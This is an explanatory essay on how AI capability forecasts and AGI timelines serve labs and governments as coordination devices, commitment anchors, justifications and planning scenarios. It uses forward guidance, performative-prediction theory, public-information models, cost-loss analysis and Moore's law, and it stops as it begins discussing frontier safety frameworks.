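# What AI capability forecasts do inside labs and governments besides predict

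## Capability forecasts and the uses they are put to

An AI capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, with or without a probability. "There is an even chance that AI will write most new software by 2030" is a capability forecast, and so is a chart that extends last year's test scores into next year. A forecast of when a named milestone will arrive is called a timeline. The most common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI differ a good deal, so a date for it means little without a definition.

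AI companies, governments, investors and research groups make or commission capability forecasts, and they use them for more than prediction. They schedule work around a forecast, use it to set when a promise falls due, and cite it to explain why they acted. A forecast might serve some of these purposes well even if its date is wrong. It might also do damage if people rely on it for something it cannot support.

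### How people make the forecasts

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe four main quantitative methods and treat scenarios as a companion to them. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; the human authors checked it and its citations.)

**Expert surveys** ask AI researchers when they expect a milestone, or how likely it is by a given year. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate was a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. When Grace's team asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the median was 2116.

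**Forecasting platforms** such as Metaculus and Manifold pool many people's predictions and reward accuracy through scoring rules or market prices. Between 2020 and early 2026, Metaculus's median date for AGI moved from about 2070 to about 2033. Platform operators need questions they can settle, so they write narrow criteria for what counts as AGI. Sarma and colleagues think these criteria probably make the dates earlier than a broader definition would.

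**Models based on computing power** start from an estimate, usually of how much computation the human brain performs, and project when AI developers will have that much available. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model gave a median date of around 2050. Analysts who later used newer trend data in similar models got central estimates around 2030. Modest changes to the biological estimates can move the forecast by decades.

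**Trend extrapolation** projects a measured trend into the future. METR, a group that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take humans. It found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In December 2025, METR estimated it at nearly five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At the same rate, it would reach about 40 hours, a working week, after three more doublings, in September 2027. Sarma and colleagues used the faster pace of the most recent data to project week-long tasks in late 2026 or early 2027.

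A **scenario** is a detailed story of one possible future, which its writers need not think likely. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a single path from the AI systems available that spring to AI that automates AI research. Planners use such stories to find out where a plan would fail.

Forecasters have good records on some short-term, well-specified questions, but nobody has a record on AGI. A survey median is the middle of a very wide spread of answers, so a manager who writes "2047" into a plan leaves out most of the forecast.

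### Forecasts, targets, promises and thresholds

Suppose a chief executive says, "Our systems will do a month of engineering work unaided by the end of 2028." This could be a forecast of what the executive thinks will happen, a target the company is aiming for, or a promise of what the company will deliver. A threshold looks similar but has no date, as in "Once our systems can do a month of engineering work unaided, we will restrict access to them."

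If 2028 ends and no such system exists, the forecast was wrong, the company missed its target, and it broke its promise, so it owes somebody an explanation. Nothing has gone wrong with the threshold, because the condition for acting has not yet been met.

Business forecasters have long complained about this confusion. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of a forecasting textbook, calls forecasts, goals and plans "three different things". A goal is what you would like to happen, and managers too often set one without forecasting whether it is realistic.

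Economists have studied a case in which a single sentence had two of these meanings at once. At the end of 2008, the US Federal Reserve had cut its policy interest rate almost to zero and had little room to cut further, so it turned to statements about future rates, which economists call forward guidance. The wording became steadily more specific. The Fed said rates would stay exceptionally low "for some time" (December 2008), for "an extended period" (March 2009), until at least mid-2013 (August 2011), and until "late 2014" (January 2012).

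In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) asked whether the Fed's "late 2014" guidance was a forecast or a promise. They call guidance *Delphic*, after the oracle, if the central bank is only forecasting the economy and its own likely response, and *Odyssean* if the bank is binding itself to a course of action, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. Both readings imply the same interest rates as long as the economy stays weak. If the economy recovers early, say in 2013, a bank that had only made a forecast would raise rates, while one that had made a promise would hold them at zero.

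The two readings also give the public opposite reasons for action. If people take "late 2014" as a forecast, they learn that the Fed expects nearly three more years of weakness, which is a reason to be careful. If they take it as a promise, they can expect borrowing to stay cheap even once business picks up, and so have a reason to spend now.

Using data from 1994 to 2007, Campbell and colleagues studied how professional forecasters responded when the Fed unexpectedly signalled higher future interest rates. In the standard model, a pure tightening of policy raises unemployment and lowers inflation. The forecasters instead revised their unemployment forecasts down and their inflation forecasts up, apparently because they took the signal as news that the economy was stronger than they had thought. A 2017 follow-up by Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes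 since the Financial Crisis*, attributes these responses entirely to Delphic guidance, in which the Fed forecasts rather than promises. However, a large part of the movement in interest-rate futures on announcement days remained unexplained, so the Fed may also have communicated some promises.

Promises of this kind are inherently weak because, by the time the bank must act, the benefit of having promised is in the past and everyone would prefer a policy that suits the present. Only the bank's reputation binds it to the promise. One proposal that Campbell and colleagues examined would replace the date with conditions, keeping rates at zero until unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent. This is a threshold in the sense above. The Fed adopted a rule of this type in December 2012 and dropped the numerical thresholds in March 2014.

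When an AI company names a year for AGI, its listeners are in much the same position as bond traders in early 2012, who could not be sure whether the Federal Reserve's guidance on interest rates was a forecast or a commitment. Staff may hear a deadline, investors a delivery date and regulators a warning. They can find out which the company meant by asking what it will do if the capability comes early or late. The analogy is imperfect because the Fed sets its own policy rate, whereas a company only partly controls when a capability arrives. A company can therefore commit much more credibly to how it will respond to a capability than to the date.

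### What else a forecast can do

The sociologist Jens Beckert argues in *The Firm as an Engine of Imagination* (2021) that firms cannot calculate the best choice when the future is truly uncertain, so they settle on a credible picture of it and act as if it were accurate. The picture gives decisions legitimacy and lets people coordinate, within and between firms, even though the real future will very probably turn out differently. On this account, people can reasonably plan around a date they have good reason to doubt. Beckert and Ergen (2020), in *Transcending History's Heavy Hand*, give the example of macroeconomic forecasts, which businesses and governments keep using to make decisions even though the forecasts keep failing. This continued use shows that the forecasts are in demand, but not that they improve the decisions.

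A forecast works as a **coordination device** when people use it to bring their plans onto one schedule. For example, a lab's leaders might expect to need a very large training run in spring 2028, so the hardware, security and hiring teams all plan for that spring. If the run slips to the autumn, all the teams are ready early, which is better than if security had been planning for 2030. Chipmakers used Moore's law in a similar way. But a shared date also gives everyone the same error, and Sarma and colleagues warn of this in AI, where forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives.

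A **commitment anchor** is a forecast used to set when a promised action is due or will be reviewed. For example, a company might forecast that in about eighteen months its models will be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and promise to have outside experts test its safeguards before then. If the capability takes three years, the company will have tested early and may need to test again, but if it takes nine months, the company can keep its promise and still test too late.

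A **justification** is a forecast that someone gives as a reason for a decision, whether or not it caused the decision. For example, a minister who has wanted a national computing centre for years might cite a forecast of AGI by 2032 in the budget speech. If the forecast had been 2045, the minister would have argued for the centre by citing the need for long preparation. Beckert reports a similar pattern with business plans, which firms use mainly to secure money from investors and rarely consult afterwards.

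Justifications can still have large effects. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays about AGI by people at the frontier of its development, draws on research on how promises about a technology attract the investment, talent and legitimacy that make them more likely to come true. Sarma and colleagues describe a related circularity in AI spending. The firms that invest most are often those with the most aggressive timelines, so their spending is poor independent evidence that those timelines are right.

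A forecast can also shift from one use to another. Beckert and Ergen recount how Ronald Reagan's administration used scenarios of industrial decline to push tax reform through Congress. This justification became a commitment that nobody seems to have intended, because the administration then had to aid struggling industries, against its own free-market agenda, to keep its promises of support.

The remaining use is **structuring preparation through scenarios**, which depends least on the forecast being accurate. Sarma and colleagues want governments to handle AGI forecasts as defence planners handle contingencies, by picking futures that are "plausible, consequential, and demanding of preparation" and working out a response to each. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Officials would similarly use an early date for AGI to work out what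 they would need and how long it would take to build.

Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for revisiting the plans, such as AI systems completing multi-week software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research. But they are wary of tying automatic responses to these triggers. They point out that AI systems had already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests meant to last for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Their proposal is therefore closer to an agreement to reconsider the plans than a promise to act in a particular way. The choice of scenario also gives whoever makes it some influence over the plan because, as Beckert notes, a scenario can make certain decisions look like necessary consequences of the future it describes.

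### Telling the uses apart

These uses often look identical on paper, since all of them can produce the sentence "we expect AGI by 2030, and therefore...". Three questions help to separate them:

1. Would the action have differed had the forecast differed?
2. Did the forecast come before the decision?
3. Did the authors of the document set out what happens if the forecast is wrong?

If a later predicted date would not have changed the minister's plans for the computing centre, the forecast served only to justify them. In the lab with the training run, a later date would have changed the whole schedule, though perhaps not what anyone built.

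Timing is the easiest of the three to check, but it can rule out a forecast's influence on a decision more easily than confirm it. A forecast made after the decision cannot have caused it, but an earlier one may have gone unread, and one published after the decision may have circulated privately for months before publication.

The question of whether forecasters planned for error raises the "late 2014" problem again. Outsiders can hold a company to its plan if it writes down what it will do when a capability arrives earlier or later than forecast. Without a written plan, the company can later call the same sentence a prediction or a pledge, whichever is more convenient.

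Public documents seldom settle whether a different forecast would have changed the action. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) reviews research on how policymakers use evidence and describes difficulties that apply directly to forecasts. Researchers have no access to what decision-makers were thinking, and the decision-makers themselves probably could not clearly separate what persuaded them from what supported a view they already held. Decisions also usually involve many people and emerge through coalitions, bargaining and rhetoric, so a forecast may have changed one person's mind while only giving another an argument for an existing position. The review finds that when officials do use scientific evidence, they more often use it to reinforce a prior opinion than to form a new one.

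A minister who justifies a decision by citing a forecast at least invites people to check the forecast. The National Research Council points out that once policymakers argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged.

The effect of evidence on a decision is clearest when someone wrote down the link between them in advance. US law uses a formula to convert census counts into seats in Congress, so anyone can work out how a different count would have changed the result. Such cases are uncommon. The National Research Council cites an estimate that programmes whose federal funding was tied to evidence of their effectiveness made up about $1.2 billion of the $670 billion in US nonmilitary discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

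Elsewhere the answer has to come from indirect signs. A co-author of the 2012 study of the Fed regularly attended the meetings of its rate-setting committee. In a footnote, he and his colleagues acknowledge that it might be tempting to ask him what "late 2014" meant, but they chose to work as outsiders with public information. They used market prices and revisions to private forecasts to measure how people had responded to the Fed's statements over the years. This did not settle what "late 2014" meant, so they used a model of the economy to work out what would follow if the phrase were a promise. An outsider studying an AI company or a ministry can also look for responses, by finding an occasion when the forecast moved by several years and checking whether the plan that supposedly rested on it moved as well.

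## What theory says about forecasts that affect decisions

An outsider who finds that a lab's plan changed when the forecast changed still doesn't know whether the plan improved. Economists, sociologists and computer scientists have built small models of this problem, each of which leaves out most of what happens in a real company or ministry. The models are valuable because they show that a forecast's accuracy can differ from its usefulness, and they let researchers calculate by how much.

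### Forecasts that move their own target

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. So many rush to withdraw their savings that within two days the bank really is insolvent. Merton, a sociologist, reserved the term self-fulfilling prophecy for beliefs that start out false and become true because of how people respond to them. He thought such beliefs were hard to dislodge because the people who held them can cite the outcome as proof, and he called the result a "reign of error". In a footnote he named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour in a way that makes it fail.

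A **performative forecast** is one whose publication changes the outcome it describes, moving it either closer to the forecast or further away. If a lab names an early date for AGI, investors may respond with money that brings its arrival closer to that date, or governments may restrict large training runs and delay it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell his argument in *Performative Prediction*, any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered him in 1954, as did Herbert Simon, who was working on election forecasts. They agreed that a public forecast changes the outcome, but asked whether some forecast could still come true after people had reacted to it.

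Their argument can be drawn on a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting outcome up the side. A forecast comes true where the outcome equals it, which is on the diagonal. Any unbroken line across the square from the left edge to the right edge has to touch the diagonal. So if the outcome has limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one public forecast comes true.

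Here is an invented example. A prominent lab announces that AGI will arrive in *f* years, and AGI then arrives in

T = 6 + 0.4f years.

For every year the lab takes off its forecast, AGI arrives about five months sooner, because the announcement attracts money and engineers. If the lab forecasts AGI in 10 years, the forecast is accurate. If it forecasts 5 years, AGI arrives in 8, which is three years later than forecast but two years earlier than if the lab had said 10.

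Whether that counts as a success depends on what one wants. A company in a hurry has a reason to forecast 5 years. Somebody who wants more time to prepare has a reason to forecast 20, which delays arrival to year 14. A campaigner who publishes an early date as a warning must be assuming a different equation, in which the number multiplying *f* is negative because governments step in.

The 0.4 also depends on how far people believe the lab. The equation can be rewritten as T = 10 + 0.4(f − 10), where 10 years is the result if nobody moves the date. Suppose the lab has said "5 years" before and been wrong, and people now respond a quarter as strongly. A forecast of 5 then brings the date forward by only six months, to 9.5 years. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes the general objection to Grunberg and Modigliani that their forecaster has to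 know the whole response, including how far people believe the forecast, so an accurate public forecast might exist without anyone ever finding it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a fuller model of an economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

The condition about sudden jumps matters for AI because governments and boards often act at a cut-off. Suppose a government imposes tight restrictions if the official forecast for AGI is eight years or less, and that AGI takes 11 years with the restrictions and 7 without them. Then no single-date forecast can come true, because any forecast of eight years or less leads to AGI in 11 years and any longer forecast leads to AGI in 7.

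When the response runs the other way, more than one forecast can come true. Suppose a forecast of eight years or less starts a race, so that AGI takes 6 years, while a longer forecast leaves everyone relaxed and it takes 15. Either a 6-year or a 15-year forecast would come true if made. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no way to choose between them, although they lead to very different outcomes. Palacio-Vera explains this kind of difference in response by noting that some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while some do the same, like depositors in a bank run. Merton's example of the second kind was an arms race in which two nations convinced that war is inevitable respond to each other's moves until it comes.

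When no announced date would come true, a forecaster can still be right, though only on average, by randomising. In the example with restrictions, the government's forecaster could announce exactly eight years a quarter of the time and eight years and a day the rest of the time. The average arrival would then be eight years, which matches the average forecast. Each individual forecast would still be wrong by either one or three years.

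Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a general version of this and gives an example of how bad the forecasts can be. In the example, an event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches between 50 percent and just above it passes essentially every statistical check but tells the audience nothing about what will happen. The expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. A forecast of zero would have made the event's probability 1 percent, with an expected squared error of 0.01.

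Perdomo also gives a practical way to find accurate public forecasts, which the 1954 results had only shown to exist. His method learns from repeated rounds of forecasting and watching what happens. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The method could work for forecasts of next quarter's test scores, but not for the arrival of AGI, because that happens only once and leaves no repeated rounds to learn from.

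#### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

Machine-learning researchers encountered the same problem in software that makes predictions about people. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) defines two standards for such a model. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would better fit the outcomes that followed from its use. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower error when each is judged on the outcomes its own use would produce.

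When a forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the stable forecast is also the one with the lowest expected error. When it does, the two can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, suppose the chance of heads is 70 percent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 75 percent is stable because publishing it makes the chance of heads 75 percent, and its expected squared error is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3 percent is an exaggeration, since publishing it raises the chance of heads only to 76.7 percent. But its expected squared error is lower, at 0.1833, because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

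So even a forecaster who is scored only on accuracy can have a motive to exaggerate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two ways to reduce forecasting error. *Learning* means fitting the world as it is, and *steering* means pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict. A forecaster's ability to steer depends on their power over the audience. A hobbyist on a forecasting platform has almost none, while the head of a leading AI company, who also decides how much the company spends, has a good deal.

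Stability alone is not a strong reason to favor a forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the resulting data never contradict the forecast. In the race example above, a research community that had settled on 6 years would see its forecast confirmed, but would never learn what would have happened if everyone had forecast 15.

Repeatedly revising a forecast to account for reactions to it sometimes leads to a stable forecast and sometimes doesn't. In the lab example, a forecaster who starts at 5 and each time switches to the date the last announcement would have produced goes to 8, then 9.2, then 9.68, approaching 10. Each step removes 60 percent of the remaining gap. If arrival were T = 25 − 1.5f, the accurate forecast would again be 10, but a forecaster who started at 9 would go to 11.5, then 7.75, then about 13.4, moving further from 10 each time.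 Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that revision converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecast, given the shape of the error measure, and otherwise may never converge. Nobody has measured how strongly AGI's arrival date responds to forecasts, or even in which direction.

### When everyone watches the same forecast

People also respond to a public forecast because they know that others have seen it. Morris and Shin (2002) built the standard model of this in *Social Value of Public Information*. They started from John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest in which the judges try to guess each other's votes. They had central banks in mind, and the discussion below restates their model in terms of AI.

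Suppose many developers each choose a date by which to be ready for some capability, which will arrive on date θ. They all see a public forecast *y*, and each developer *i* also has a private estimate *x*. The forecast and the estimates each equal θ plus an error, and all the errors are independent. The public forecast has precision α and each private estimate has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error.

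Each developer wants its date to be close to the truth and also close to the dates that others choose. The coordination motive *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on being close to the others. The best choice for each developer is then

(1 − r) × (its best guess of θ) + r × (its best guess of everyone's average choice).

To find how much weight the public forecast gets, suppose every other developer puts weight *k* on its private estimate and 1 − *k* on the public forecast.

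1. A developer's best guess of θ is the ordinary precision-weighted average, (αy + βx)/(α + β).
2. Its best guess of the others' average choice is *k* times that guess plus (1 − k)y. The others' private errors cancel out across a large group, and it knows exactly which public forecast they saw.
3. Putting both into the rule above gives a weight on the private estimate of β(1 − r + rk)/(α + β).
4. In equilibrium all developers use the same weight, so this must equal *k*. Solving gives k = β(1 − r)/(α + β(1 − r)).

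The weight on the public forecast is what remains:

α/(α + β(1 − r)).

With no coordination motive this is α/(α + β), the weight that the forecast's precision justifies. As *r* rises, the weight rises too, although the forecast is no better. The developers are still acting rationally. A developer whose private estimate is later than the public forecast knows that the others have read the forecast too, so it expects them to plan for an earlier date than its own estimate, and moves its plans towards theirs. The others reason the same way about it, and each further round of this reasoning puts more weight on the public forecast.

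To get the cost of this, note that each developer's final error is the public error times its weight plus the private error times its weight. Squaring, and using variances of 1/α and 1/β, gives the expected loss:

(α + β(1 − r)²)/(α + β(1 − r))².

In Morris and Shin's model, the group's total welfare depends only on how far people's actions are from the truth. People also compete to be closest to others' actions, but that contest is zero-sum, so its gains and losses cancel across the group.

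The table uses β = 10 and r = 0.75. The last column shows what the loss would be if developers weighted the two sources by precision alone.

| Public precision α | Weight on public forecast | Expected loss | Loss with precision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public forecast) | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.133 | 0.091 |
| 1.25 | 0.33 | 0.133 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.100 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

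With α = 1, the public forecast's typical error is about three times that of a private estimate. Weighting the forecast sensibly would still have cut the developers' loss from 0.100 to 0.091, but they give it three times that weight and end up worse off than if nobody had published it.

#### How often does this happen?

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the mathematics but argued that readers had drawn the wrong lesson from it. Making the public forecast slightly more precise does harm only if α/β is below (2r − 1)(1 − r), which peaks at one eighth when r = 0.75. For harm to occur, then, the public forecast must be less than an eighth as precise as a typical private estimate, and people must care more about matching each other than about being right. Svensson thought central banks' forecasts were very unlikely to be that imprecise, because central banks spend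 far more on gathering data than any private firm does, and he cited evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts beat private ones.

He also worked out when a public forecast is better than none, which is a harder condition to meet. The public precision α must exceed β(2r − 1), which is half the private precision when r = 0.75. The row with α = 5 shows this threshold. A public forecast as precise as the private ones always meets the condition.

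In their reply of the same year, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions. They pointed out that the second threshold is high when coordination dominates. At r = 0.95, the public forecast needs 90 percent of the private precision. They also noted that public and private errors may be the same errors, a possibility the original model had ruled out by assumption.

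In their example, two people's private estimates share a common error, perhaps because both absorbed the same flawed conventional wisdom. A central bank can publish a forecast that partly reflects that conventional wisdom, or ignore some of its information and publish a noisier but independent one. With one plausible setting of the numbers, the first forecast is twice as precise but has a higher expected loss, 0.389 compared with 0.347. Svensson preferred a setting in which the bank is less exposed to the common error. In that setting, publishing the best estimate is clearly better, with a loss of 0.2. The better choice therefore depends on how much of the public forecast's error its audience already shares.

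Which of these cases an AI forecast resembles depends on the audience and the question. Officials in most ministries have essentially no private estimate, and Morris and Shin show that a more precise public forecast always helps people with no private information. At the other extreme, a lab forecasting what its own next model will do has seen training results that outsiders haven't, and its private estimate could easily be more than eight times as precise as a public one. If the lab shifts its plans towards a popular public date to keep in step with rivals, it may well be ignoring good information.

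The one-eighth condition looks hard to meet for AGI. A public forecast with an eighth of the precision of private estimates has nearly three times their typical error, and it's doubtful that insiders' AGI dates are that much better than published ones. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines, as one would expect if private estimates are poor. The worry about shared errors is more relevant here, because labs and forecasters have close ties. A new public forecast that averages this community's views may look precise mainly because its members all made the same mistake.

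#### When coordination is worth something

Morris and Shin's result also depends on coordination being zero-sum, but a lab whose teams all prepare for the same training run gains when their plans agree. Suppose the lab's loss gives a weight of 0.25 to the teams' average squared distance from the truth and 0.75 to the average squared gap between two teams' plans. With the numbers above (α = 1, β = 10, r = 0.75), the teams behave as before. The public forecast still raises their average squared distance from the truth from 0.100 to 0.133, but it reduces the average squared gap between their plans from 0.200 to 0.102 and the total loss from 0.175 to 0.110.

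So the same overreaction to the same mediocre forecast does harm among rivals trying to outguess each other but helps colleagues who need to be ready together. Angeletos and Pavan (2007) treat this more generally in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*. In their analysis, people who gain from acting alike respond more strongly to public information, which makes the total of their actions more volatile. Whether the added volatility is worth accepting depends on how valuable it is for them to act alike.

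A public forecast can also hurt the field as a whole, because independent private errors cancel out in the average plan and the public error doesn't. In the example, the average plan would be exactly right without a public forecast, but has an expected squared error of 0.082 with one. Real private errors never cancel completely, but a public forecast still makes the average plan less accurate. If some developers are ready too early and others too late, those who prepared early may be able to help the rest, whereas nobody is ready if everyone planned around one published date that was two years too late.

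Morris and Shin also mention a slower effect. If everybody follows the public number, a private estimate is worth less to its owner, and people stop paying to produce good ones. Morris and colleagues add that a central bank that succeeds in shaping market beliefs will increasingly find its own views repeated when it looks to the market for information. A government that publishes an AGI date and then surveys companies about their plans could, within a year, mistake its own forecast for independent evidence.

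One extension of the model gives a stronger argument against publishing. James and Lawler (2007) let the central bank use its information to set policy as well as announce it, and found that disclosure is then always undesirable. The result doesn't carry over directly to an AI company that forecasts and acts, because the central bank in the model is trying to serve everyone, while a company mostly serves itself. If a company keeps its forecast private and is the only one to act on it, the rest of society has no assurance that it will do so for everyone's benefit.

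### Whether to act on a warning

Suppose a lab's security director can't change when the next generation of models arrives and doesn't care what rivals do. The director has to decide whether to strengthen the lab's defences before then, and has a forecaster who sometimes warns that the models will be dangerous. Meteorologists use the cost-loss model for similar decisions, such as whether to grit the roads before a possible frost.

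Suppose a dangerous event causes a loss of L = 100 unless someone acts beforehand. Acting costs C and prevents the whole loss. The event happens on 30 percent of occasions (the base rate). The forecaster warns before 70 percent of events (the hit rate) and on 30 percent of the occasions when no event follows (the false-alarm rate).

In a hundred occasions, then, there are 30 events. The forecaster warns of 21 and misses 9. Of the 70 occasions without an event, the forecaster raises a false alarm on 21 and stays quiet on 49. A director who follows the forecasts pays C on 42 occasions and suffers the loss on 9. The average cost per occasion is

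0.42C + 9.

A director who ignores the forecaster has two alternatives. Always acting costs C every time, and never acting costs 30 on average.

| Cost of acting C | Follow the forecast | Always act | Never act | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2 | 10 | 30 | Always act |
| 20 | 17.4 | 20 | 30 | Follow the forecast |
| 30 | 21.6 | 30 | 30 | Follow the forecast |
| 60 | 34.2 | 60 | 30 | Never act |

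Following the same forecaster saves the director money in the middle rows and loses money in the others. At C = 10, defending every time would have been cheaper than following the forecasts, which leave the director undefended on the 9 occasions the forecaster misses. At C = 60, defending against false alarms costs too much.

Following the forecasts is better than always acting if 0.42C + 9 is less than C, which means C is above about 15.5. It is better than never acting if 0.42C + 9 is less than 30, which means C is below 50. With L = 100, the forecasts are therefore worth following if C/L is between about 0.16 and 0.5. The lower limit is also the probability of an event when the forecaster gives no warning (9 in 58), and the upper limit is the probability when the forecaster warns (21 in 42). A forecast helps only if it moves the probability across C/L, the point above which acting is better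 than not acting.

The cost-loss model gives a way to sort policies. If an action costs little enough relative to the loss, the director should take it whatever the forecaster says, and arguing about timelines is a waste of effort. Such an action is one form of **robust policy**, which is worth its cost across the plausible range of arrival dates. Policies with a middling cost relative to the loss are **timeline-contingent policies**. They are worth their cost only if the milestone comes within a certain period, so a better forecast is worth paying for. Sarma and colleagues observe that two decision-makers, such as a government official and a venture capitalist, can accept the same forecast and reach different conclusions. Under the model, both can be right because they face different costs and losses.

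The usual measure of accuracy is a poor guide here. Someone who always says "no danger" is no use to anybody, but would match this forecaster's record of being right 70 times out of 100.

A less accurate forecaster can be the better one to hire if protection is cheap, disaster is expensive, and the forecaster rarely misses an event, even with many false alarms. For example, a nervous forecaster who catches 95 percent of events but raises false alarms on 60 percent of non-events would be right only about 57 percent of the time. Following this forecaster would cost 0.705C + 1.5 on average. At C = 10, that is 8.55, compared with 10 for always acting and 13.2 for following the more accurate forecaster.

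The model's weak point is its assumption that acting prevents the whole loss. If the security upgrade would prevent only half of it, the useful range of C drops to between about 8 and 25, and an upgrade costing 30 is no longer worth making in response to a warning. Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasts usually leave out the effect of acting. An official learns little from a 20 percent chance of an event unless someone also estimates how much a given action would change that chance.

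No one knows the hit rate or false-alarm rate for AGI forecasts either, because there are no past arrivals to count. People who dispute whether AI forecasts are good enough for policy are partly disputing what to assume in place of those rates. An official can still work backwards from a measure's cost. If it costs 60 percent of the loss it would prevent, the official should ask whether any available forecast justifies a probability above 60 percent.

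#### Why a useful warning can look like a bad one

Suppose acting on a warning prevents the event itself, as well as the loss. The 21 correctly predicted events then never happen, so the record shows 42 warnings followed by nothing and 9 events with no warning, which gives the forecaster a measured hit rate of zero. A director who fires this forecaster raises the cost per occasion from 17.4 to at least 20 (at C = 20).

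*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast of a disease's spread that leads to drastic public health measures, then looks wrong in hindsight largely because the measures worked. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that doctors predict a patient's risk of a condition in order to prevent it. A fair test of such forecasts needs some record of what people did in response, and ideally some cases where they did nothing. When a lab changes something because of a warning about AI, it should therefore record the change at the time, since two years later a prevented incident and a false alarm will look the same.

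### Moore's law as a schedule

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a technology forecast that became an industry's timetable. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year and expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling about every two years.

By the 1990s the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, was using Moore's law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, including one in 1994. According to Sarma and colleagues, this let firms, investors and governments coordinate their long-term planning and research spending. An international roadmap followed and ran until 2016. Moore said in 1996 that something like his law becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" once established, because everyone in the industry can see that a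 firm that drops off the curve will fall behind.

His remark describes two of the mechanisms above. The forecast influenced the outcome it predicted, because firms spent what they had to to meet it. It was also a useful coordination device. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software, mostly from different companies, and a machine that is ready two years before the rest has no buyers. The suppliers therefore gained from agreeing on a date, even if a slightly different one would have worked as well.

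It is harder to say how much the forecast sped up progress, because nobody can observe the same industry without it. The roadmaps show that firms planned around Moore's law, and Moore, a leading participant, testified that he thought it drove them. But engineers might have kept up a similar pace anyway, and the roadmaps might mostly have kept suppliers from being ready too early or too late.

AI timelines lack several things that made this possible, including a stable measure of progress. Engineers can count the components on a chip, and that count meant much the same thing in 1994 as in 1974. AI tests keep becoming too easy to separate the best models. The MMLU test, which covers expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 percent against roughly 90 percent for human experts. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4 percent, and the leading models'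 scores were soon too close together for the test to be much use in comparing them. "AGI" is a worse measure because people define it differently. METR's task lengths come closer to a common measure, but the industry has not adopted them as a schedule.

AI also has no joint body like the one where semiconductor firms met to debate and revise a common roadmap. The most influential AGI forecasts come from single teams or individuals, and Sarma and colleagues found that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Each company names its own dates, but recent proposals for labs to agree to limit the speed of development would need a similar shared forum.

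The chip industry could also check its forecast every couple of years and correct it, as Moore did in 1975, while a forecast of AGI can be decisively tested only once. The firms that planned around Moore's law all wanted the next doubling to arrive, but some of the people who follow AI timelines don't want the forecasts to come true. The same date may therefore lead a lab to order more chips and a government to restrict what the lab can do with them.

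## How company safety frameworks use forecasts

An AI company can try to avoid arguing about dates by tying its precautions to what its models can do. It does this in a **frontier safety framework**, a document that names the AI capabilities it would consider dangerous and sets out what it will do when its models reach them. These commitments usually take an if-then form. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. The trigger, called a **capability threshold**, has no date, so the company doesn't seem to need a forecast of when its models will reach it.

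Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three frameworks depend on forecasts, mostly ones that look months ahead.

### The forecasts inside an if-then rule

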